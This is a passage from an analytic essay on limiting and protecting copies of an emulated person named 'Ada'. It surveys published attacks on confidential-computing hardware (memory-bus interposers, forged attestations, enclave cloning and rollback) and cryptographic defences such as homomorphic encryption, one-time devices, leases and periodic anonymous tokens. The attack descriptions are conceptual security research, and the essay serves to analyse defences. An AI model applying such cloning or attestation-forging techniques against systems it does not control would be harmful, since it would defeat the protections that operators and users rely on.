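The costs of the first two come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, and it worked on Intel machines whose official status was fully up to date.

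They also got past NVIDIA's protection without breaking its encryption. With a forged Intel attestation, they could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and run GPU workloads with no protection.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), TEE.fail and Battering RAM both rely on a weakness in how memory is encrypted, which is that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same string. An observer who can't read the memory can still recognise repeats. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up the stronger protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and that a software update cannot restore it on current processors. This is a problem for Ada because an emulation would need even more memory than the customers Intel made the change for.

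The processor also can't tell whether encrypted memory holds the latest value, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *DDRop*. On TDX, they copied a victim's memory in readable form and then restored the original data without the victim noticing. They also got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. After Battering RAM, Intel had recommended an optional integrity mode in its newer chips as additional protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode protects a victim's memory from tampering by a machine with a different key, but does not stop an attacker from forging the attestation of his own machine.

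The vendors' replies are consistent, and they had stated the limitation years earlier. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue vulnerability notices for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on that later attack. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a similar answer from Intel and AMD, and says the damage to AMD's product was more limited.

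This may be acceptable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company has guards and a reputation to lose. It is much worse for Ada, whose host owns the machine, profits from extra copies and can open the case whenever it wants. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list supply-chain tampering and government-compelled access as attack routes, and either would be enough for a state that wanted to read a dissident emulation.

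### Guarded buildings and software attacks

One response is to accept only machines in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now check that a server is in a trusted data centre, or keep a list of approved processors. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates. Ada's licence could require her hosts to use approved chips in buildings run by a third party, with cameras and regular hardware inspections. This would probably stop most tampering by hosts. But Ada would have to trust whoever guards the building, and the registry could use a list of approved chips to learn where each of her instances runs.

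Guards can't stop software-only attacks, and several appeared against AMD's product in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich that gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestations. The researchers reported a 100% success rate. AMD treated Fabricked as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates.

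A second attack, Mior, corrupts the same routing inside the processor that Fabricked exploited. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that the attack also lets a host read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes it alongside Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in AMD's protected machines.

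*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract a root secret from AMD's Milan processors. Each chip uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestations. A machine compromised in this way can therefore prove that it is up to date and still be insecure, so a registry that checks for the latest firmware would still accept it.

### Why a forged attestation defeats both the count and the privacy

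If one of Ada's hosts can forge attestations, it could set up an unprotected computer and sign a statement that the computer is an enclave running the approved emulator. Ada's trustee would find the signature valid and send the file key, giving the host a readable copy of Ada.

The same false attestation also makes the count unreliable. The host can alter the emulator so that it reports one instance to the registry and starts 50. The registry sees five instances across three hosts, each with a validly signed attestation, and has no reason to investigate. A private count that relies on attestation therefore adds no protection if the hardware fails, because the registry relies on the same signature that persuaded the trustee to release Ada's key.

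An attack that only reads memory is nearly as bad, because the memory contains the mind. A host that copied Ada out of a genuine enclave could run her on an unregistered machine while the original instance kept reporting an honest count.

Updates would not undo the theft of Ada's file, because she can't replace her childhood memories the way a bank replaces stolen card numbers. Anyone with the stolen file could start copies of her for as long as it exists. If an attestation key were stolen, the registry could revoke it after discovering the theft. It might also detect one chip attesting to more instances than it could run, but only if attestations identify individual chips, which would reduce Ada's privacy about her location.

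Chuang and colleagues obtained the secrets of an entire blockchain network by attacking a single machine. The network, Secret Network, promises private contracts, but all its validators, the computers that run it, shared one master key, which the researchers extracted. Ada could give each instance a different key, but this would help less than it does for a blockchain, because all five instances share memories, and those memories are only as private as the least secure of her three hosts.

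### What a host can learn from outside

Even an unbroken enclave leaks information through *side channels*, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that an outsider can observe. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) summarises a paper by researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA (a German security institute) and Google. They claim that a malicious cloud host can use timing and shared caches to learn which parts of memory a protected program uses, and infer sensitive data from that. Intel replies that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance, which amounts to writing software whose memory use does not depend on secrets.

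Following this advice could greatly increase the computation a brain model needs. The efficient way to run one is to do work only for neurons that fire, but then the pattern of memory use follows the pattern of brain activity. To hide that pattern, the emulator would have to do the same work for every neuron at every step. If a neuron fires once a second on average and each step is a millisecond, only one neuron in a thousand fires in any given step, so treating all of them alike could multiply that part of the work by up to 1,000. Because GPUs are good at uniform work, some emulators may process every neuron anyway, and following the advice would add little to their work.

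Power use is a cruder signal. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a protected GPU drew 545 watts when busy 68% of the time and 712 watts at 83%, so a host with an electricity meter could tell roughly how hard Ada's hardware was working. Timing could also reveal activity if a step takes longer when more neurons are active. Partly for this reason, NVIDIA's protected mode restricts fine-grained timers and disables detailed profiling, but the host still controls the building's power supply and network cables.

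No one knows how much this would reveal about Ada. Total power use might distinguish sleep from waking, while a detailed record of memory use could come much closer to a brain scan, especially if the host knew which neurons each part of memory held. Running the emulation at a constant pace and sending messages of fixed size at fixed times would hide a good deal of this information, but would waste computing power.

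### Protecting a mind with mathematics alone

The first part of Christiano's proposal does not require trusted hardware. It gives a digital person a virtual home, where she decides what she sees and hears, whom she listens to, and when to pause. He estimates that the home could use terabytes of memory before it added much to the cost of running her.

To keep the operator out, he would apply *indistinguishability obfuscation* to the person and the home together. This method rewrites a program to make its code unreadable without changing what the program does. Unreadable here means that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one was obfuscated.

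The method works on a fixed calculation, while a person keeps changing. Christiano therefore obfuscates a small *controller* that advances the person one step at a time. Write *S*ₜ for Ada's mental state at step *t*, *x*ₜ for what reaches her from outside, *y*ₜ for what she sends out, and *C* for the calculation that advances her:

(*S*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ) = *C*(*S*ₜ, *x*ₜ).

The host holds only an encrypted and signed version of *S*ₜ, which it passes to the controller along with *x*ₜ. The controller has a secret key hidden in its unreadable code. It checks the signature, decrypts the state, computes the next one, encrypts and signs that, and returns it with *y*ₜ. The signature stops the host from editing Ada between steps, for example to make her more obedient. The scheme doesn't require trusting a manufacturer, and a device on the memory bus would pick up nothing useful.

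The problem with obfuscation is that it slows computation, by a factor that Christiano puts closer to ten billion than to ten. If the factor were ten billion, one second of Ada's thought would take over 300 years to run.

His less computationally demanding version does most of the calculation with *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a toy version of the RSA cipher encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. Multiplying 8 by 27 gives 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, and 18 is also the encryption of 6. Whoever did the multiplication never needed to know the original numbers. *Fully* homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, which is enough for any calculation. The host could then run Ada's encrypted brain itself, and the obfuscated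 controller would only have to verify and decrypt the results.

Christiano guesses that fully homomorphic encryption will eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. At that speed, an eight-hour working day for Ada would take between one and eleven months. If 550 GPUs could run her in real time without protection, doing the same under encryption would take 55,000 to 550,000, whereas the 13% overhead of an enclave would add fewer than 100. Christiano also describes ways to have untrusted computers do the work and prove they did it correctly, and would not be surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of two. That figure is little more than a guess, since he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible.

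Today's software is much further away. TFHE, a well-known homomorphic scheme, takes on the order of ten milliseconds on one processor core to compute a single encrypted logic gate. An ordinary processor does the equivalent in less than a nanosecond, so TFHE is more than ten million times slower. That figure overstates the slowdown for Ada, because other schemes pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted block and lose far less speed on plain arithmetic. But those schemes are slow at comparisons, and a model neuron that fires at a threshold makes a comparison at every step. The host also couldn't skip silent neurons, since it can't see which ones are silent. Computing every neuron closes the side channel through memory use, but it adds the possible thousandfold slowdown on top of the one from encryption.

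Christiano lists weaknesses that faster computers would not fix. An attacker could break the cryptography, or send the home trillions of hostile inputs until one exposed a flaw in its software. The attacker might also talk the person inside into giving up her own code.

A compromise that might take less computation is to leave the controller unobfuscated and put it in a small tamper-resistant chip. The four physical attacks in the table all tapped the connection between a processor and separate memory modules. A controller small enough to run entirely inside one chip would not use that connection. Using such a chip would bring back the need to trust a manufacturer, and the brain itself would still have to run under homomorphic encryption.

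The larger difficulty for a copy limit is that Christiano's controller protects what Ada thinks but doesn't restrict how often she runs. He says that a malicious operator could still run multiple copies, return her to old snapshots or end her early. The host would only have to copy the encrypted state and the controller to a second machine, where both would work normally, and nothing would alert the registry. To prevent that, the controller would have to need fresh permission from outside before each step.

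## Keeping one permitted instance from being cloned or rewound

An attestation does not include a count of instances, so a host may be able to run Ada twice without tampering with the hardware, breaking encryption or running anything other than the approved emulator.

He can misuse her saved file in two ways. *Cloning* means starting a second instance from the same program and saved state, while *rollback* means restarting an instance from an earlier saved state. Rollback is possible because an enclave protects a program only while it runs. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, point out that once the power is off, someone can replace the saved state with an older version undetected. The older version is genuine, so its encryption and signature are still valid.

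Rollback can defeat the purpose of a limit without raising the number of instances running at once. A host could restore a fresh Ada for every task and have the disposable workers that Shulman feared, without ever running more than five at once. Christiano worries more about manipulation. An attacker could save a snapshot of a person and try a billion inputs on it until one produced the response he wanted. The person might also have told him things before being rewound that she no longer remembers.

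### How a host clones an enclave

Briongos and colleagues distinguish two forms of cloning. In live cloning, someone copies a running program together with its memory. SGX is designed to prevent this, because the processor assigns each encrypted page of memory to one enclave and blocks other enclaves from using it. In non-live cloning, someone copies only the program and its saved file, and starts them again. This fails on a different machine, because the chip there derives a different sealing key, but it works on the same machine. A host can start as many enclaves from one program as its system resources allow, all of them get the same sealing key, and Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism for telling them apart.

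In Ada's case, the host could wait until one emulator had received her file key and sealed her state to disk, then start a second instance of the same emulator on that machine and give it the sealed file. The second instance would open the file, and two Adas would be running on a key that the trustee released only once. The emulator could be required to report every start to the registry, but the host controls the network and could block the second report, or let it through and claim that the first instance had crashed.

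Engineers have not yet fixed this weakness. *ODYSSEY* (2026), a design for confidential blockchains, describes it in enclaves generally and leaves a defence to future work.

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 applications built on SGX and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning. Eleven of the 14 had no protection against either cloning or rollback, and the other three used counters that stop rollback but not cloning. The sample came from two public lists of SGX papers and projects, and more than half of the entries had no complete open-source code, so the rate of about one in five is a poor estimate for commercial products. The three with counters are more worrying for Ada, because their designers had thought about misuse of saved files and still left the applications vulnerable to cloning.

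Cloning can also damage privacy. Two of the 14 applications use an enclave to mix requests from many people so that nobody can tell who sent which. A malicious operator can run a separate clone of the mixer for each person, so that each person's requests are no longer mixed with anyone else's. A registry that used such a mixer to hide which host sent which report would have the same problem.

### Why a counter stops rollback but not cloning

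A *monotonic counter* is a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) explains the usual procedure. Whenever an enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the saved file. After a restart, it compares the value in the file with the counter. If the counter is at 42 and the file contains 41, the file is out of date and the enclave refuses it.

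The check happens only when an enclave loads a file. If the host starts two enclaves while the counter and the file both say 40, both pass, and both can go on running. They might be expected to collide at the next save, but Briongos and colleagues show how an attacker can avoid even that. Their example is BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, with a counter added as other researchers had recommended. Applied to Ada, the attack would go like this:

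1. Two clones are about to save, and the counter stands at 40.
2. One clone raises it to 41. The host pauses that clone before it can read the new value.
3. The other clone raises the counter to 42.
4. The host lets both continue. Each reads 42 and writes 42 into its file.

The host now has two different saved Adas, and both pass the counter check. If the hardware raised the counter and returned the new value in a single operation, the clones would get 41 and 42, and this trick would fail. But the two would still run side by side until the next restart.

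One application in the sample, Proof of Luck, prevents cloning by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for a clone. It also leaves none for other programs, but that would matter less for an emulated person, who would fill her machines anyway. However, Briongos and colleagues say that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud.

Where counters exist, they are slow. *CRISP* (2024) compares several types and finds that Intel's own are too limited to be practical, while those in separate security chips are slow and short-lived. It favors counters in a kind of flash memory that lasts much longer. Brandenburger and colleagues put a typical increment at several milliseconds. If each took five, the counter could advance 200 times a second, and Ada would think at a fifth of human speed if she needed one increment for every millisecond of brain time.

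If the emulator instead saved her once a second, the host could crash her just before each save and restart her from the last one, which would still match the counter. At 1,000 times human speed, each attempt would give him almost 17 minutes of her thought. A second counter, raised at every start and reported to the registry, would at least let the registry limit daily restarts.

### Detecting a clone on the same machine

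*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) presents CloneBuster, which lets an enclave look for its own clones without outside help. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the machine share. Which part of the cache an enclave uses depends on its program, so clones use the same part. The enclave fills that part with its own data and repeatedly times reading it back. If the enclave is alone, the reads are fast. If a clone is running, the two keep pushing each other's data out, and some reads become slow. A simple classifier then checks whether the pattern of read times indicates a clone.

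The program adds about 800 lines of code and slows the application by at most 4%. Briongos and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 0.99, even when another program was using the cache heavily. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of clones caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. Briongos and Soriente also describe an extension that tolerates a set number of clones, so a machine licensed for two Adas could raise an alarm only at the third.

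Even so, a score of 0.99 may be too low for a test that someone's life depends on. If one check in a hundred gave a false alarm, an instance that checked every hour would stop for no reason about once every four days. The emulator would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

The larger limitation is that CloneBuster works only within one machine. Sealing prevents Ada from being opened on other machines, but her emergency backup has to be an exception. If a host can start that backup on a second computer, CloneBuster can't detect the copy. The method also relies on a shared cache, which can leak information about Ada's thoughts. Giving every enclave a private cache would improve her privacy but stop CloneBuster from working.

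### Relying on witnesses outside the machine

An outside witness can keep information that an enclave loses when it restarts. The simplest witness is a central service that every instance contacts before it continues. Brandenburger and colleagues object that this moves the problem to another party, adds a delay, and creates a single point of failure. If the registry ran the service, it would also see every time Ada was paused or restarted.

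Other designs divide the job among several machines. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes two. In ROTE, a group of enclaves jointly keeps the counters, and a majority takes part in each read and write. In Nimble, a majority maintains chains of hashes in which each hash fixes everything before it, and the operators can replace members of the group.

However, a dishonest operator could clone the group itself by setting up two groups at the start, when there is no earlier record to compare with, and letting each approve its own Ada. Briongos and Soriente note that ROTE relies on a trusted administrator during setup, and that a later system, Narrator, uses a blockchain instead. According to *Chimera* (2026), companies run replicated services inside enclaves, such as Microsoft Azure's Confidential Ledger, but most systems of this kind ignore rollback, and the existing defences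 reduce either speed or availability.

Brandenburger and colleagues propose that a program's users detect cloning and rewinding themselves. Each user keeps a short record of the latest reply and includes it in the next request. If a malicious host splits the users between two clones, the clones' histories diverge, and someone will notice if the host ever lets the two groups mix again. In tests, a simple database using this method ran at 72–98% of its speed in an ordinary enclave.

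This should suit emulated people fairly well, though that is an inference. Ada's friends, her bank and her other four instances could all keep such records, and a clone who phoned one of them would soon expose the host. But a clone who only checks invoices and never speaks to anyone Ada knows would go unnoticed. The witnesses also have to trust one another, and the registry may not want to rely on Ada's friends.

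| Defence | What it can stop | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware counter | Rollback on one machine | The chip's maker |
| CloneBuster | Clones on one machine | The chip's maker, and a cache that programs share |
| Central service | Rollback and cloning | The operator's honesty, and a working connection |
| Group of enclaves | Rollback and cloning | A majority of the group, and whoever set it up |
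| Records kept by users | Forks whose users later meet | Users who trust one another |

### Signing every input

The second part of Christiano's proposal aims to give a digital person "the right to a single timeline". He adds a small tamper-resistant chip to the controller that advances her. The chip has a secret key and a counter *k*. When it receives an input *x*, it signs the pair (*x*, *k*) and raises *k* by one. The controller advances the person from step *k* only if the input comes with the chip's signature for that step.

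Suppose Ada is at step 7 and her host asks her to write a report. The chip signs the request together with the number 7, and its counter moves to 8. The host has kept a copy of her state at step 7 and now wants that copy to answer emails instead. The controller requires a signature on the new request with the number 7, but the chip will never sign another request with that number. The copy can receive only the original request, and it will write the same report.

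This is much stronger than a counter that an enclave checks when it loads a file, because a clone and the original can't do different things for even one step. But it assumes the controller is deterministic. If the controller drew fresh random numbers at each step, the host could rerun a step until he liked the result.

Christiano also wants people to be able to copy themselves on purpose. To do this, a person gives her controller the public key of a second trusted chip, ideally one the manufacturer has certified, and the controller starts a new copy tied to that chip.

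Ada could approve a hundredth chip as easily as a fifth, so to enforce a copy limit, the controller would have to require the registry's signature on each chip as well as Ada's approval. The registry would sign only five chips. It would then have a list of the chips Ada runs on, which is the kind of metadata that anonymous tokens are meant to hide from it. It could also refuse to sign a replacement when one of her chips failed, which would give it power over whether that instance survived.

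Christiano says a trusted outsider could do the signing instead of a chip, if the emulated person were willing to wait for a network round trip with every new input. To someone running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-millisecond delay would feel like ten seconds.

### A hundred devices with two secrets each

Christiano has another version that needs only a simpler device, which stores two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) had earlier used a similar device that takes a single bit, outputs the matching key and then destroys itself. With enough of these, they could turn any standard program into one that can be run on only one input. They pointed out that software alone can't achieve this, because anyone can copy software and run it again.

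In Christiano's scheme, a trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number. Its two secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on that number with a 0 and with a 1. Ada's controller always has a list of 100 devices for her next step, and advances her as follows:

1. The host submits an input, together with the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the step after.
2. The controller hashes all this into a string of 100 bits and shows the host the string.
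3. The host asks each device for the secret that matches its bit. If the 30th bit is 1, for example, he asks the 30th device for its signature on 1.
4. The controller checks all 100 signatures and then advances Ada.

A smaller example with four devices shows why this prevents cloning. Suppose the host's first input gives the string 0110. He collects the four secrets, and Ada advances. He then returns to his saved copy and tries a different input, which gives 0011.

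| Device | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The secrets from devices 1 and 3 work for both inputs. Devices 2 and 4 have each already released one secret and won't release the other, which the second input requires, so the copy can't proceed.

Christiano mentions that two inputs with the same string would break the scheme. Four devices would be far too few, because they allow only 16 possible strings and the host would soon find such a pair. Even 100 are probably too few, because a host who is free to choose both inputs needs only about 2⁵⁰ attempts. At ten billion hashes a second, which is realistic for a good graphics card, that would take less than two days. About 256 devices would make the search infeasible.

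The number of devices is the main practical obstacle. At 100 devices per input, Ada would use up 8.64 million a day if she received one new input per second. *One-Time Programs* (2022) is a blog post on a later attempt to build such programs from the hardware in phones and cloud services. According to the post, the special devices that researchers assume they can use do not exist.

Christiano would like to replace the trusted devices with a quantum computer holding a quantum secret that nobody outside the controller can duplicate. Before each step, the controller would make the computer change the secret irreversibly and prove that it had done so. He gives this "at least 85% odds" of working, but calls the idea vague and says it needs new analysis. It would not protect Ada against anyone who copied her before she set it up. It would also fail against an attacker whose quantum computer could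 run her and her virtual home in superposition, meaning in many possible versions at once, because the attacker could then undo the whole process. The scheme can't simply drop the assumption that attackers lack such a computer, as *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) notes that one-time programs are impossible even in an idealised quantum setting without some assumption about the hardware.

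### Posting to a public ledger

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested a method that needs no special devices. An emulated person would regularly post her name, a hash of her mental state and a pointer to her previous post on a public blockchain. She would wait until the chain had grown by many blocks and then read it. If she found too many posts under her name, she would refuse to keep running.

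A host could try to deceive her with an old version of the ledger. *Giving State to the Stateless*, by Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, analyses this attack for enclaves and shows that storing a program's state on a ledger does not prevent forks. An enclave has no trusted clock and receives the ledger only through its host, so the host can present an old version, with valid proofs of publication, and then supply new inputs.

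Their remedy is to make the host publish a commitment to each input on the ledger before the program will use it. The program also checks that the ledger has exactly as many entries as it has taken steps. To run an earlier Ada on a new input, the host would need a ledger entry for that input at the old step, but that step already has an entry for a different input. He can still replay an old step with its original input, which gives the same output as before.

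The commenter's method also miscounts copies that repeat each other exactly. Suppose a host starts two Adas from one saved state and gives them identical inputs for an hour. Their states remain identical, so their hashes and their pointers to the previous post do too, and both write the same message. The host can publish it once and show the result to both, and each Ada will find the single post she expected. Even if he publishes it twice, a reader can't distinguish two people from one message sent twice after a network error. The commenter concedes this, and says that without true randomness the method limits only the number of distinct copies.

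Including a random number from the chip in every post would make the two Adas distinguishable. But Kaptchuk and colleagues remove such randomness and derive all the program's random choices from its inputs, so that a host can't get a different outcome by rerunning a step. To have both protections, the emulator would need to keep the random number in the post from affecting Ada's thoughts.

How much an exact duplicate matters depends on the reason for the limit. The duplicate produces no extra work, since its output is the same, and it would show up in the ledger as soon as its inputs differed. But if Ada is suffering, there may be two people suffering. The licence counts every instance that advances, so the duplicate would be a breach even while its inputs stayed the same and it did not show up in the ledger.

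Refusing to run also causes problems. Ada may want a sixth instance and decide not to refuse, so the rule would have to be built into the controller. If every instance stopped when there were six posts, a malicious host could halt all five legitimate instances by starting a sixth. Stopping only instances without a registered slot would be safer, but someone would have to assign the slots. The posts would also be public, so anyone could see when each Ada was active, and the commenter suggests using the ledger to work out how fast a person is running.

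### When the rule leaves nobody running

A rule that never allows two instances in one slot must sometimes leave the slot empty. Suppose the registry loses contact with a machine that runs one of Ada's instances. The machine may have crashed, or someone may have cut its network cable while Ada goes on working. In both cases the registry receives nothing. If it approves a replacement at once and the cable was cut, two Adas will be running. If it waits for proof that the first has stopped, the slot may stay empty indefinitely, because a crashed machine may never send that proof. Better cryptography doesn't help, because there is no message to verify.

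Engineers usually handle this with a *lease*, which is permission to run for a fixed time unless renewed. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) mentions T-Lease, a design for trusted leases in enclaves. With a 60-second lease, an instance that can't renew must pause when the lease expires, and the registry can then safely approve a replacement. If the machine crashes just after a renewal, the slot is empty for nearly a minute. The interrupted instance of Ada would not experience the gap, but her other instances, running at 1,000 times human speed, would live through about 17 subjective hours.

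A one-second lease would shorten the gap to about 17 minutes of subjective time, but any network fault longer than a second would pause a healthy Ada. Leases also need a clock that the host can't slow down. If he could make her one-minute lease last an hour, he could keep the old instance working long after the registry had approved a new one.

Counters can do lasting harm when a server crashes. Brandenburger and colleagues describe a crash that happens after an enclave raises its counter but before it saves the matching file. The newest file then looks old, so the enclave wrongly detects a rollback by an honest host. A power cut at that moment could make Ada's latest saved state unusable. Some procedures recover by repeating the interrupted operation, but they require either a program that always gives the same result or changes to the hardware.

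Another commenter on Christiano's post raised a more serious objection, that backups may become impossible to run. Starting from an old backup is a rollback, which the scheme forbids. The backup could be brought up to date by giving it every signed input since it was made, in the original order. If the last backup is three hours old and Ada runs at 1,000 times human speed, that means 125 subjective days of recorded inputs. A hostile host has no reason to keep them, and a fire could destroy them along with the machine. If the signing chip is destroyed too, Ada can never run again, even from a fully updated backup.

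The commenter suggests that trusted parties could certify the loss and authorise a restart from the backup, though Ada would lose everything since that backup was made. Businesses have a milder form of the problem, since they often restore old data for good reasons, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes secure and auditable rollback for cloud applications. For Ada, three of five trustees might have to sign each restart, which would go on a permanent record. They should act only after the old lease has expired, in case the missing instance is still alive. But anyone who bribes three trustees can rewind her by having them certify an accident that never happened.

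How strict the rule should be depends on whom it is meant to protect. If the concern is votes or wages, running a sixth Ada for one minute does hardly any damage, and the law could allow a short overlap after a crash. Ada could also avoid the overlap by running four instances and keeping the fifth slot free, so that a replacement could start immediately without exceeding the limit. This would reduce her working capacity by a fifth. If the concern is an interrogator, a one-minute overlap is far too long, because it would give him about 17 subjective hours alone with a copy of her.

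## Giving each running instance an anonymous token

Signed chips and leases would show the registry where and when Ada runs, which is much more than it needs to know. Before an instance runs, the registry has to be sure that the instance fills one of the licensed places, but it doesn't need to know whose place that is.

The simplest method uses *blind signatures*, which work a little like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Every hour Ada sends the registry five disguised random numbers, and the registry signs them without seeing the numbers themselves. She removes the disguise, and each of her instances shows one signed number. The registry recognises its signature but can't tell whom it signed for.

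*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) reports that one-time tokens of this kind are already widely used online. However, the issuer has to produce a new token for every use. Ada would need 43,800 a year, and she would have to identify herself for each batch, so the registry would know in which hours she was running. She could collect a year's supply in advance only if the registry kept a separate signing key for every hour, because otherwise she could use the whole supply at once. If someone used a number twice, the registry could refuse it but would not find out who had cheated.

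### A dispenser that refills every hour

A better method comes from work on copied devices. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the problem using car sensors that report dangerous roads. If each sensor identifies itself, its reports reveal where the car has been, but if the reports are anonymous, someone can capture one sensor and flood the traffic service with false data.

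Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen had proposed a solution in 2005. Each sensor gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid certificate. Such proofs use random numbers that must never repeat, because anyone who sees two different proofs made with the same random number can calculate the prover's secret. Their scheme exploits this weakness by deriving the random number from the current time period. A sensor that reports once per period uses a new number each time, but a copy that reports in the same period has to use the same number, and the two reports together expose the secret.

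Their scheme allowed only one report per period, and it was slow. Most of the computation in this kind of cryptography is exponentiation, which means raising large numbers to large powers. A sensor needed 57 + 68*k* exponentiations per report, where a cheat succeeds with probability 1 in 2ᵏ. Keeping that probability to about one in a million (*k* = 20) took 1,417 exponentiations per report.

Camenisch and colleagues designed a faster scheme, called periodic *n*-times anonymous authentication, that allows *n* reports per period. Ada first identifies herself to the registry and obtains a *dispenser*, which contains her secret key, a secret number *s* called the seed, and the registry's signature on both. She and the registry each contribute randomness to the seed, so she can't choose it. Only she learns the result, and the registry signs the key and seed without seeing either. The dispenser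 can produce *n* new tokens in every period, so she never has to return for more.

To show a token, an instance first receives a random number *R*, the *challenge*, from whoever is checking. It replies with a serial number *S* and an identity tag *E*:

*S* = *F*(0, *t*, *J*)

*E* = *pk* · *F*(1, *t*, *J*)ᴿ

Here *t* is the number of the current period, *J* is a slot number from 0 to *n* − 1, and *pk* is Ada's public key. *F* is a *pseudorandom function*, a formula whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, *s*. Camenisch and colleagues use *F*(*x*) = *g*^(1/(*s* + *x*)), where *g* is a public number and *x* combines the three inputs into one number, much as 1, 14 and 2 could become 11402.

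A dispenser always gives the same serial number for the same slot and period, and a number that looks unrelated for any other slot or period. The identity tag is Ada's public key multiplied by a mask, *F*(1, *t*, *J*)ᴿ. The mask uses 1 where the serial number uses 0 because, if both used 0, anyone could calculate *E*/*S*ᴿ and recover her key.

The instance also gives a zero-knowledge proof that the slot number is in range, that *S* and *E* follow the formulas, and that the registry signed the key and seed used to compute them. Without this proof, Ada could invent serial numbers.

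### How a second use reveals the identity

A small example shows why one token hides Ada's identity but two reveal it. Suppose the tag is calculated by multiplying a secret by the challenge, adding her identity, and taking the remainder after division by 101. Her identity is 37, and the secret for this slot and hour is 58.

| Challenge | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 37 + 58 × 3 = 211 | 9 |
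| 5 | 37 + 58 × 5 = 327 | 24 |

The answer 9 alone reveals nothing about the identity, because every possible identity has some secret that would give 9. Identity 12, for example, would give it with secret 100. With both answers, the registry can subtract one from the other to cancel the identity, which leaves 2 × secret = 15 modulo 101. The secret must be 58, because 2 × 58 = 116, which is 15 modulo 101. The registry can then find the identity by subtracting 3 × 58 from 9, which gives −165, and adding 202 to bring the result back into range, which gives 37.

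The real scheme does the same sum in the exponents. From two tags *E* and *E*′ with the same serial number and challenges *R* and *R*′, the registry calculates

*F*(1, *t*, *J*) = (*E*/*E*′)^(1/(*R* − *R*′)), and then *pk* = *E*/*F*(1, *t*, *J*)ᴿ.

This works only if the challenges differ. If two clones of Ada both received the challenge 3, both would answer 9, and the registry would learn nothing from the second answer. The verifier has to choose a fresh random challenge every time, because Ada would always choose the same one, and two offices must not take their challenges from the same list. The challenge must also never be zero, because the answer would then be 37, which would reveal Ada's identity even if she had done nothing wrong.

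### Five instances and a sixth

Suppose Ada's dispenser allows five tokens an hour. Her first five instances use slots 0 to 4, and each shows one token at the start of the hour. The registry receives five serial numbers that look unrelated, mixed with everyone else's. A sixth instance has to reuse one of those slots, because it can't give a valid proof for slot 5. If it uses slot 2, its serial number will already be on the registry's list. The registry can then refuse the instance at once and calculate Ada's public key from the two tags.

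The key identifies the owner of the dispenser, who may not be the person who copied it. A host who restarts Ada from an old file could make her show a token twice, which would reveal her identity even though he was the one who cheated. Acting on a match without investigating further would therefore be unfair.

Camenisch and colleagues prove that if a user is honest, the registry and all the verifiers together learn nothing from her tokens beyond what they can learn from other circumstances. Those circumstances could reveal a lot. If one of Ada's hosts has no other customers, a token that arrives from its network address is almost certainly hers. To prevent this, her instances would have to send their tokens through a relay that many hosts share.

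Camenisch and colleagues measure computation in *multi-base exponentiations*, which are products of several powers, such as *g*ᵃ*h*ᵇ. Each takes about as long as a single exponentiation.

| Step | User | Registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining a dispenser | 3 | 3 |
| Showing a token, *n* greater than 1 | 35 | 20 |
| Showing a token, *n* = 1 | 13 | 8 |

At *n* = 1, a user does 13 operations in Camenisch and colleagues' scheme, compared with 1,417 in Damgård and colleagues' scheme. By this count the gap is about a hundredfold, though Camenisch and colleagues claim only that their scheme is an order of magnitude faster.

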